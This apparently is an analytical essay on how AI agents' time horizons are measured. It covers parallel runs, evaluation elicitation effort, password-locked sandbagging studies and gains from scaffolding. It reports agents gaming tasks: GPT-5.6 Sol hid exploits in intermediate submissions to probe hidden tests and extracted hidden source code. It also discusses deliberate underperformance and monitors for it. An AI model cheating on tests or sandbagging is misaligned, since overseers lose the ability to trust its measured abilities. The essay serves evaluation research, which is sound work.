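McFadyen and colleagues compared serial and parallel token use by dividing a fixed token budget among different numbers of runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, one run could use 30 million tokens or ten runs could use 3 million each. They counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

| Benchmark | Total budget | One run | Ten runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
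|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |

On the first three benchmarks, the model works with tools in an environment that keeps its changes. One run did better than ten runs sharing the same total budget until that budget was close to the limit, because a tenth of a small budget is not enough to finish the work. Even at the limit, ten runs added only 3 to 6 points. Unlike METR's agents, the model could make several submissions within a single run, so both sides of the comparison already had some of the benefit of trying again.

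Splitting the token budget across several attempts is risky when measuring time horizons, because the longest tasks need the most tokens. Ten small runs may raise the success rate on two-hour tasks but leave each run with too few tokens to finish a ten-hour task. The measured horizon could then rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger.

The large gains on the two question-answering benchmarks need a different check because the language model GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and ten runs give a lenient grader more chances to pass a wrong one. When checked against two stronger models on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect submissions, so ten attempts would inflate the score by about half a percentage point at most.

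HealthBench's 28-point gain is much less secure. The differences between the grader's scores and those of the stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Random errors of this kind inflate pass@k, because it counts a task as solved if the best of several scores is high enough. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go equally often in both directions, but they would cancel only in an average. For example, if the errors were normally distributed, an answer that deserves 0.20 would reach the pass mark of 0.38 about 23% of the time. With ten independent attempts, at least one would pass 92% of the time. The real effect is smaller because the grader's errors cluster on particular questions, but it could still account for a good part of the gain.

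On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from parallel runs than older ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten runs than with one, although that result is based on 12 problems. Each benchmark's trend is uncertain because it is based on only six models. If the pattern holds for METR's tasks, pass@k horizons would rise somewhat more slowly than METR's horizons, because repeated attempts would help the older models most.

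### What if the agent cheats?

All these calculations assume that a pass means the agent did the task. METR counts passes obtained by cheating as failures. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cheated in only about 4% of its runs on the longer task sets, but counting those runs as successes would lengthen its horizon by 42%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. At a slope of 0.58, the success rate near the horizon would have to rise by about seven percentage points to produce that change. The hacks were probably concentrated on tasks of about that length or longer, where a changed result affects the fit more. METR's automated monitor had caught 95% of known hacks by other models, so it probably missed few here, unless this model cheated in unfamiliar ways.

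Cheating made METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol unusable. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways, and a hypothetical example shows why the results differ so much. An agent attempts a two-hour task ten times and succeeds eight times. It also attempts a 16-hour task ten times, with two honest successes, four honest failures and four cheated passes. Because there are only two task lengths, the fitted curve goes exactly through both success rates.

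| Treatment of cheated runs | Example: success on the 16-hour task | Example: 50% horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol: 50% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 2 of 10 | 5.7 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard | 2 of 6 | 8 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 6 of 10 | 38 hours | over 270 hours |

If cheated runs count as failures, the curve falls from 80% at two hours to 20% at 16 hours, crossing 50% halfway between them on the logarithmic scale. If they count as successes, the curve is still at 60% at 16 hours and crosses 50% only beyond the longest task, so the horizon comes from extrapolating a shallow curve.

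Discarding the cheating runs has a moderate effect in the example because six honest runs remain on the long task. If the agent had cheated in all ten, only the two-hour task would remain, and there would be no way to estimate how fast success declines as tasks get longer. Discarding similarly left METR with no data on several informative long tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

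METR's suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so there is little to make up for the missing ones. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on this suite. Two of the three estimates are above that limit, as is much of the interval around the third.

### Which treatment is right?

Counting cheated runs as failures is right for measuring how often the agent delivers an honest solution in this setup. It can understate the model's ability, because an agent that copied the answer might have solved the task without copying. It can also overstate that ability, because any cheating that reviewers miss still counts as success.

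Evaluators who discard the runs in which an agent cheated are assuming that it would otherwise have succeeded as often as it did in its honest runs on similar tasks. This overestimates the agent's ability if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, and underestimates it if the agent cheats whenever it notices a shortcut.

Counting runs that exploit a loophole as successes is the hardest scoring choice to defend. A task is rated at 16 hours because a person needs that long to solve it honestly. If a person could find and use the loophole in ten minutes, an agent that uses it has completed a ten-minute task. Finding a loophole in a test environment does take skill, and that skill is relevant to someone worried about agents escaping control.

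The true figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is probably much closer to 11.3 hours than to 270 hours, but we can't establish this from the measurement alone. The two figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, or 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. This gap is much larger than the sevenfold difference between AISI's small and large token budgets.

METR therefore relied instead on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones on software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. The benchmark results are more useful than the trend, which makes a sudden jump less likely in advance but cannot rule one out for a particular model.

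A stricter definition of success would also shorten the horizons of agents that never cheat. METR scores its tasks automatically, and in follow-up work it found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole. A program can pass every test and still be too poorly written or documented for the people who have to maintain it. For a buyer who needs usable work, even GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes may be an overestimate.

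## How much depends on the evaluator's effort and the tools provided?

The same model can succeed or fail depending on how well the evaluator has prepared the test, and failures caused by a missing tool or a wrong setting look just like a lack of ability. Removing seven faulty tasks made GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon 28% longer, and a small experiment suggests a higher reasoning setting could have a larger effect. When researchers deliberately hid a model's ability, fine-tuning (further training, usually on examples of good work) mostly recovered more of it than prompting did. It is unclear how much each extra week of an evaluator's work lengthens a horizon, because no published study seems to have varied that effort systematically on a time-horizon suite.

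### What the work consists of

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's definition of elicitation, which includes fine-tuning the model on the tested ability, optimising prompts, combining several agents, and connecting whichever tools help most. Under this definition, the effort should also reflect the resources of the people who might misuse the model. The reviewers gave the developer 75% on this point, partly because it did not say what resources it assumed those people had.

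METR does part of this work. It chooses the scaffold, fixes faults on its development set, and gets each new model running properly. For an unreleased model, that last step means debugging unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface, and for an open model it means finding a provider that runs it correctly. The roughly 1,000 scored runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair. METR's description of its procedure does not mention fine-tuning, so it probably measures models as their developers trained them.

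Better tools may matter more than better instructions. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a program that automatically improved a scaffold that started with only Bash. The final version solved 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points, tools 3.3, and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools) 2.2. The new system prompt (the model's standing instructions) lowered the score by 2.3 points on its own. At a pass rate of about 70%, and with GPT-5's slope of 0.58, the gain from memory would make a time horizon about 1.4 times as long, and the gain from tools about 1.2 times. The smaller effects may be noise, since two points are only about ten of the benchmark's 500 problems.

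Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before acting. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, tested the model GLM-5.1 in Claude Code at three settings, with 60 attempts at each. When the agent received feedback, its success rate rose from 25% at the low setting to 28% at medium and 38% at high. If its success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, the rise from low to high would correspond to a doubled time horizon. But the difference is only eight successes, which could arise by chance more than one time in ten. Without feedback, the agent succeeded 4 times at low, 2 at medium and 11 at high.

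An evaluator can also mistake an easy test for evidence that the reasoning level makes no difference. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes tests of Claude Opus 5 on two programming tasks at five reasoning levels. The researchers first confirmed that the setting reached the model. The score was the same at every level, although the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest on one task. They had chosen that task because a score of 29 out of 31 seemed to leave room for improvement, but faults in their scoring code had caused the two missing points. After they fixed the code, every level scored 31.

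### What happens when evaluators remove spurious failures

METR found similar faults in its own suite when it reviewed failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some failures looked genuine, but others occurred because the agent lacked something the task required or because the instructions were ambiguous. Excluding the seven tasks that METR identified as problematic lengthened this model's horizon by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. The same percentage increase would bring GPT-5's horizon to about 2 hours 55 minutes.

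When METR removed the seven tasks and also counted runs that succeeded by cheating as successes, the most generous treatment of cheating, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice the published figure. METR still considered that horizon far from concerning.

These corrections are probably too large, because METR looked for faults only in failed runs. A broken task can also produce a false success, for example when its tests accept a program that doesn't work. Reviewing only failures misses these errors, so the corrections can only favour the agent.

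Suppose an agent attempts ten four-hour tasks and passes five, a success rate of 50%. Two of the tasks it failed are broken, and two of the tasks it passed have tests that accept wrong answers. A reviewer who reads only the failures would remove the two broken tasks, raising the success rate to 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. Reviewing the passes as well would remove two more tasks and bring the rate back to 50%, or 3 out of 6. If success falls with task length as quickly as it does for GPT-5, reviewing only the failures would overstate the time horizon by a factor of 1.8.

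METR calls its review "highly biased" for this reason. It checks successful runs for cheating, which removes some false successes, but incorrect work can also pass without any cheating.

Removing a broken task also assumes that the agent would have done about as well on a working version as on other tasks of that length, but the agent might have failed the repaired task anyway. Repairing the task and running it again is safer, but takes more work. The 28% is still a reasonable estimate of how much the faults METR found could matter, but not a correction to apply to every published horizon.

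### What METR has to take on trust

An evaluator with two weeks of access cannot learn everything a developer has found out about its model over several months. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR therefore introduced an "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI about the model and its training. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading.

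METR used the checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. As mentioned earlier, OpenAI said that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. It also said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that METR's measurements fitted the trend OpenAI expected from the increase in training compute, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed for its assessment that all these unverified statements were true.

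The assurances are useful because OpenAI would probably know if a simple change made the model several times better. But the promise about techniques covers only those that OpenAI knew about and considered drastic. It might not cover a tool that lengthened the horizon by half, and it wouldn't cover a method that nobody had tried. The statement about the expected trend partly guards against such omissions, but it also comes from OpenAI.

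The timetable shows how much an outside evaluator depends on the developer. METR received its first version of the model on 4 November 2025 and what became the final version on 7 November. On 12 November, METR learned that a bug might have affected the model and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It then collected the main results and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Without the warning, METR might have published a time horizon for a faulty version of the model. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it did not change any conclusions because of their review.

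METR could check one of the assurances indirectly, because a model that was underperforming on purpose might show it in its written reasoning. METR examined 81 transcripts through a mix of automated monitoring and human reading. The monitor flagged seven runs, all of them false alarms. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of such reasoning. METR found no evidence of deliberate underperformance but described its evidence as weak. The check also does not detect abilities that a model fails to show for unintentional reasons, such as an unsuitable tool.

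### Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

Normally, nobody knows a model's true ability, so it is impossible to say how much of it an evaluator has missed. Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability themselves. They train a password-locked model, which performs like a weaker model unless the prompt contains a certain password. They then try to recover the ability without the password and calculate

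share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 30% when locked, 80% with the password and 70% after elicitation, the method has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, or 80%.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) used this method on small models with about seven billion parameters. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the locked model's real ability, however many there were.

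They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations because it rewards the model's own correct answers. This often worked, but it failed when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward. For example, a model locked to imitate a very weak model at mathematics made little progress.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They found that both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but that only fine-tuning worked for writing code, according to Le, Tan and Williams-King's *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026). Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

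In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the test more realistic by not telling the evaluators which models were locked to hide an ability. The evaluators tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, but neither gave reliable results. Some irrelevant prompts improved ordinary models as much as the relevant ones improved the locked models. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both locked models, although the researchers trained one of them on the relevant task only after the exercise.

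That task is the most relevant one here because it required an agent to use tools to solve capture-the-flag problems. One demonstration raised the model's success rate by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain from the demonstration did not come from the ability that the researchers had hidden. The demonstration may have taught the model to use its tools better. The extra gain is a problem for measuring hidden abilities, but it may not be one for measuring risk, since anyone able to fine-tune the model could get the same improvement.

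Le and colleagues tested eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions. But it recovered at most 19% when a model had also been trained to resist elicitation, even though that model still performed almost normally with the password. This is strong evidence that a model can have an ability even when fine-tuning fails to recover it.

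The most recent results are less favourable to fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*. Accuracy was 51% to 58% with five worked examples in the prompt and 18% to 39% with fine-tuning. In a separate test, four models were instructed to underperform, with no change to their training, and fine-tuning did better than prompting on three of them.

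| Study | How the researchers hid the ability | Result of prompting | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Password | Not the focus | Nearly full recovery on most tasks, with good demonstrations |
| *The Elicitation Game* | Password, some with added resistance | Worked for questions but not for code | Worked for both |
| Taylor and colleagues | Password | Unreliable | Full recovery from one demonstration |
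| Le and colleagues | Password | Not compared | 90–103% of the hidden performance |
| Le and colleagues | Password with added resistance | At most 2%, with a trained prompt | At most 19% |
| Niyigaba and colleagues | Password | 51–58% accuracy | 18–39% accuracy |
| Niyigaba and colleagues | Instruction to underperform | 28–73% accuracy | 62–74% accuracy |

The last row shows accuracy on general-knowledge questions, using the better of two prompting methods and the better fine-tuning result for each model.

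Le's and Niyigaba's results may conflict because of how they fine-tuned. Niyigaba and colleagues took all their demonstrations from one set of 400 general-knowledge questions and chose their training settings on the same set. The training might not have carried over to the final test if its questions were too different from those 400, or if there were too few examples. The results also varied a lot between repeated trials. On one of the locked models, full fine-tuning averaged 28% with a standard deviation of 17 points, so an evaluator who tried it only once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

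I still expect fine-tuning to recover more than prompting in most cases, if good demonstrations are available. But the evidence comes almost entirely from short questions and small programming problems, given to models that researchers had altered for the experiments. A model that fails a ten-hour task may have no hidden ability for fine-tuning to recover. It may instead lack a tool or lose track of its work. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that such fine-tuning experiments do not measure what tools or scaffolds add.

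Fine-tuning is also harder on long tasks, because a skilled person would need ten hours to produce one demonstration of a ten-hour task. If the demonstrations resemble the test tasks too closely, fine-tuning may teach the model how to do those tasks instead of bringing out abilities it already had. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but an agent that never completes the task never receives a reward. A developer can do this work more easily than an outside evaluator with two weeks, which is another reason METR has to rely on what developers tell it.

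### How much does extra effort gain?

The original time-horizon study gives little help with this question. Kwa and colleagues did not measure the same model's horizon after one, two and three weeks of elicitation work, so it is impossible to tell whether the third week raised it.

In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, the evaluators missed a 35-point improvement on the capture-the-flag task because they ran out of time. They had 80 person-hours for the stage in which they could train the models, but didn't get to try training on that task. The researchers found the improvement afterwards. This doesn't show that another 80 hours would usually bring such a gain, because the researchers had deliberately given the evaluators something to find.

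*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) comes closer to measuring the returns to effort, although an AI model did the work. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, at four levels of reasoning effort. The weaker model's average score rose from 0.711 at the lowest level to 0.793, 0.807 and 0.856 at the next three, with no clear plateau. If success fell with task length at the rate it does for GPT-5, an increase from 71.1% to 85.6% would make the time horizon 2.9 times as long. But running more trial evaluations while writing the scaffold did not predict a better result.

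The gain may be larger than evaluators could expect with a frontier model, because Opus 4.7 could put some of its own knowledge into a scaffold for a weaker model. Engineers testing a new frontier model have no stronger model to draw on. A higher reasoning setting also isn't equivalent to an extra hour of a person's work. Still, the experiment suggests that evaluators could automate some elicitation work. How much they could do would then depend less on the number of engineers and more on the cost of computation.

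## How far can later scaffolding raise the horizon of a released model?

An evaluator has a week or two with a new model, but users and the developer can keep improving its setup for years. If the original test was competent, better scaffolds alone will probably multiply the model's measured horizon by one to two in the first year. Spending ten times as much per task could bring the total increase to about six times the original horizon where the agent can check its own work. These figures are inferences, because no published study seems to have retested one unchanged model year after year on a time-horizon suite.

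### Three ways a released model can improve

Users can build a better scaffold around the same weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Running the model can also become cheaper, so the same money pays for longer runs or more attempts. Both change what people can do with the old weights without a new release. The developer can also train the model further, but this produces a different model, which an evaluator can test again.

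Cheaper inference lets a user buy more tokens, but it doesn't change what the weights can do with an unlimited budget. Part of the yearly price fall that Epoch AI estimated comes from smaller models replacing larger ones, but suppose the cost of running the same weights still fell to a fifth. The same money would then buy five times the tokens. Near Ord's saturation point, where the slope is one tenth, that would make the horizon 5^0.1, or about 1.2, times as long. On AISI's cyber tasks, where 20 times the tokens gave seven times the horizon, the same calculation gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

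Scaffolding and training are harder to separate, because they fix some of the same failures. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) compared them on SWE-bench Verified. A model reached 65.2% by revising its own scaffold, 67.5% by reinforcement learning, and 69.5% by alternating between the two, so the scaffold added only 2 points once training had changed the weights. But scaffolds proposed by Claude Opus 4.8 beat fine-tuning on Opus's solutions by 4.1 points. *CoTrace* (2026) also alternates between scaffold revision and training, because each training update changes the failures that the next scaffold has to address.

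### The estimates of 2023 and 2024

The first broad estimate came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare improvements measured on unrelated benchmarks, so they converted each one into training compute. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with an enhancement as a plain model trained with compute C′, then

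compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reports no new experiments. It expresses the gain from an enhancement as the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount, and usually derives a lower bound from published results. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

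| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 1 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
| An agent scaffold for programming (LATS) | over 10 on one benchmark | about 80 |
| A trained checker that picks one of 100 solutions | over 26 on one mathematics benchmark | 200 |
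| Training a model to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 1 |

Most of the post-training enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues warned that the gains were often specific to one kind of task and that it was unclear how they would combine or change with larger models.

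These numbers are a poor guide to what scaffolds can add today. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so a new scaffold can't add those gains again. Also, no established formula converts training compute into a time horizon.

METR (2024) compared the effects of OpenAI's training of GPT-4 with those of METR's own scaffolding work. It gave agents 195 tasks, including small programming jobs, server repairs and research questions, with 500,000 tokens per task. With a basic scaffold, the raw GPT-4 model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, while the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and act as an assistant, succeeded on 30%.

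METR then kept that version of the model and improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. In the final scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

This is the closest thing to a retest of a released model, because the scaffolds roughly represented a year of METR's development work. At GPT-5's slope of 0.58, an eight-point gain would correspond to a horizon about 1.5 times as long. With 95% margins of six points on each score, the true gain could be as large as about 16 points, or a factor of 2.3. By the same conversion, the gain from OpenAI's training would correspond to a factor of about 12. Both conversions are very rough, since the tasks had no human times.

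The gap between training and scaffolding is probably exaggerated, because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model and had selected some tasks because a GPT-4 agent could already do them. But METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, and it left many known techniques untried. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so a later scaffold isn't necessarily an improvement.

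### Newer systems and the models underneath them

In three results from 2026, the setup raised the score by 20 points or more, compared with METR's eight points.

| System | Base model's own score | Score with the better setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7%, $26,098 for the run | 99.9%, $18,817 for the run |
| Johan Land's solver on ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9%, $1.90 per task | 72.9%, $38.99 per task |
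| Google's AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19%, at most 1 million tokens per problem | 48%, at most 48 hours per problem, no token limit |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from the same day for OpenAI's flagship model with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold is the same for every developer's models and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other scaffold, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

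The two scaffolds' best scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is nearly as large when both use the same one. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 98.6% with the adapter. It still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none". The adapter also used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and reasoning setting that both scaffolds solved.

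OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages as the history grew, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

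In both results, the adapter removed a limitation of the standard scaffold rather than improving on what the models could do at release. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and already used both settings in its own products. If the first test of a model's time horizon had a similar fault, the estimate could be far too low, and correcting the fault would look like rapid progress in scaffolding.

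A gain from scaffolding could also look like progress in the model. Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard scaffold, so the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) is a better example of later scaffolding, because it describes a system built around models that other people had released. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Land's system generated up to 29 candidate answers by presenting each puzzle as text, as an image and as a programming problem. Three instances of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind all the candidates together and chose two answers, the number that the benchmark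 allows.

GPT-5.2's score of 52.9% is the natural baseline because it supplied 21 of the 29 candidates. The other eight came from Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the 20-point gain can't be attributed to any one frozen model. The scaffolded run also cost about 20 times as much per task as the baseline, partly because of failed requests to OpenAI's service. Land's own run on the public puzzles cost about ten times as much as the baseline and scored 76.1%.

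Most of the gain in Land's data seems to have come from making many varied attempts. Of 167 public test grids, the full system solved 128, and a simple vote among the candidates would have solved 120. At least one candidate was correct on 144 grids, so a better judge that only chose among the candidates could have added at most about 16 to the full system's total.

The AI co-mathematician is the most relevant of the three to long work. It was tested on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that divides the problem among parallel lines of work, other agents that search the literature, write code and attempt proofs, and reviewers that send faulty arguments back. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, without letting the developers see them. The system solved 23 of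 48, including three that no system had solved before.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model on which most of the system runs, scored 19% under tighter conditions. Epoch AI's usual setup, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, forces an answer at 660,000 tokens, ends the run at one million, and stops any code after 30 seconds. The co-mathematician had no such limits, and its proof-writing agent could also call Gemini Deep Think, a more expensive reasoning system. A tenfold token budget alone added about 12 points for the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, so a good part of the 29-point gain may come from the larger budget and Deep Think.

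### Why none of these gains converts into hours

Estimating a time horizon requires success rates on tasks of different known lengths. In ARC Prize's human tests, people attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or about one every ten minutes. A better score on ten-minute games doesn't show whether the agent could now do a ten-hour task. FrontierMath problems can take a researcher hours or days, but Epoch AI hasn't published a measured human time for each one.

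The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need, so it isn't a success rate either. If we treat it as one anyway and apply GPT-5's slope, going from 62.7% to 99.9% would make the horizon about 2,000 times as long. The adapter's score at maximum effort, 98.6%, would make it only 87 times as long. The two adapter scores differ by just 1.3 points, so the calculation is meaningless this close to the top of the scale.

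The conversion gives more plausible factors of about 2.8 for Land's system and 5 for the co-mathematician. But both systems also called other models and used larger budgets, so we can't use either factor to estimate how much a better scaffold alone would raise one model's time horizon on METR's tasks.

### The case for large gains

Evaluators have hardly tested some of the most promising kinds of scaffold, such as teams of coordinated agents, on long tasks. A project that takes a person a week often has parts that several agents could do at once, each with a fresh context window.

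*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and total computation. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent, which would raise a success rate of 30% to 54%. The study may understate what teams can do with more computation, because each team had to share a single agent's budget.

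Scaffolds built for a particular field can also bring large gains. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), an automatically evolved scaffold raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the USPTO benchmark from 50% with mini-SWE-agent to 66%. At GPT-5's slope, that gain corresponds to a time horizon about 2.2 times as long. The weaker DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 31% to 56%. A general evaluation won't include a scaffold like this for every field in which a model might be dangerous.

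Finding such scaffolds no longer takes much human work. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well frontier models improve another agent's scaffold, given feedback and a fixed number of trials. The achievable gains varied a lot with the task and the starting scaffold, so an average over benchmarks can hide a large improvement in one field. Because newer models do the searching, people could find better scaffolds for an old model long after its developer has stopped working on it.

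Scaffolding may also produce large gains on very long runs, such as the two days that the co-mathematician could spend on a problem, because memory, planning and review should matter more there.

### The case for small gains

General scaffolds have repeatedly matched specialised ones. METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over general scaffolds, and expects that the difference probably isn't huge for other recent models either. *HarnessOpt-Bench* likewise found no consistent benefit from pairing a model with its developer's own coding scaffold. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the benchmark's problems both in ChatGPT and in Epoch AI's ordinary scaffold. The two runs solved partly different problems, so counting both attempts raised the total to 17%.

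Teams of agents also have drawbacks. Kim and colleagues found that teams did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Agents that worked independently let errors spread, and messages between agents lose some of the information that a single agent keeps in its history. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that a single agent did better than a team at every capability level under a fixed user simulator, though the team's planning agent couldn't see the tools it was assigning work for. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose with larger teams.

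Kim and colleagues also estimated that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. An agent succeeds more often than that on tasks at its 50% horizon, so a team probably would not help there. With a slope of 0.58, success falls to 45% on tasks about 1.3 times as long as the horizon. Teams could help mainly on tasks longer than that, and only if the work divides well. This argument is loose, because the 45% figure describes average scores on whole benchmarks and their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results.

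More checking by other agents also has limits. The co-mathematician's developers report that an agent sometimes rewrites a flawed argument until the reviewers can no longer find the error. In other cases the agents never agree, and their reasoning gets worse with each round.

Gains may also be small because newer models can do on their own what earlier models needed scaffolds to do. In *Harness-Zero*, the evolved scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 75% to 91% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, but GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 96% without it and gained nothing. *Harness-Zero* then tries to train the benefits of a scaffold into a model's weights. Land expects the gap between his kind of system and its best single model to narrow, and reports that newer models had already begun to close it at a fraction of the cost.

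This happened quickly on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, both plain models. The co-mathematician's 48% followed in May 2026. By September, OpenAI had reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra, although on a corrected version of the problem set.

But this argument is about the next model. GPT-6 Astra's score doesn't make Gemini 3.1 Pro any less capable inside the co-mathematician. A new model usually makes old scaffolding work irrelevant within months to the question of who has the best agent, but the full gain from scaffolding still counts when estimating what someone could do with weights that are already public or stolen.

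### A range for the horizon multiplier

The estimates below are inferences from this evidence. They assume unchanged weights, a first test without serious faults, and tasks like METR's.

With the same token budget, a year of scaffolding improvements will probably multiply a released model's horizon by between 1 and 2, with a central guess of 1.4. METR's year of work on GPT-4 suggests a factor of about 1.5, and its comparison with Claude Code could have failed to detect an improvement of up to about 1.7 times. The evolved scaffold multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 2.2 on one benchmark, but raised it by only one point on a second and slightly lowered it on a third. The true factor has perhaps a one in five chance of exceeding 2, mainly because nobody has properly compared scaffolds on tasks that take a person several days.

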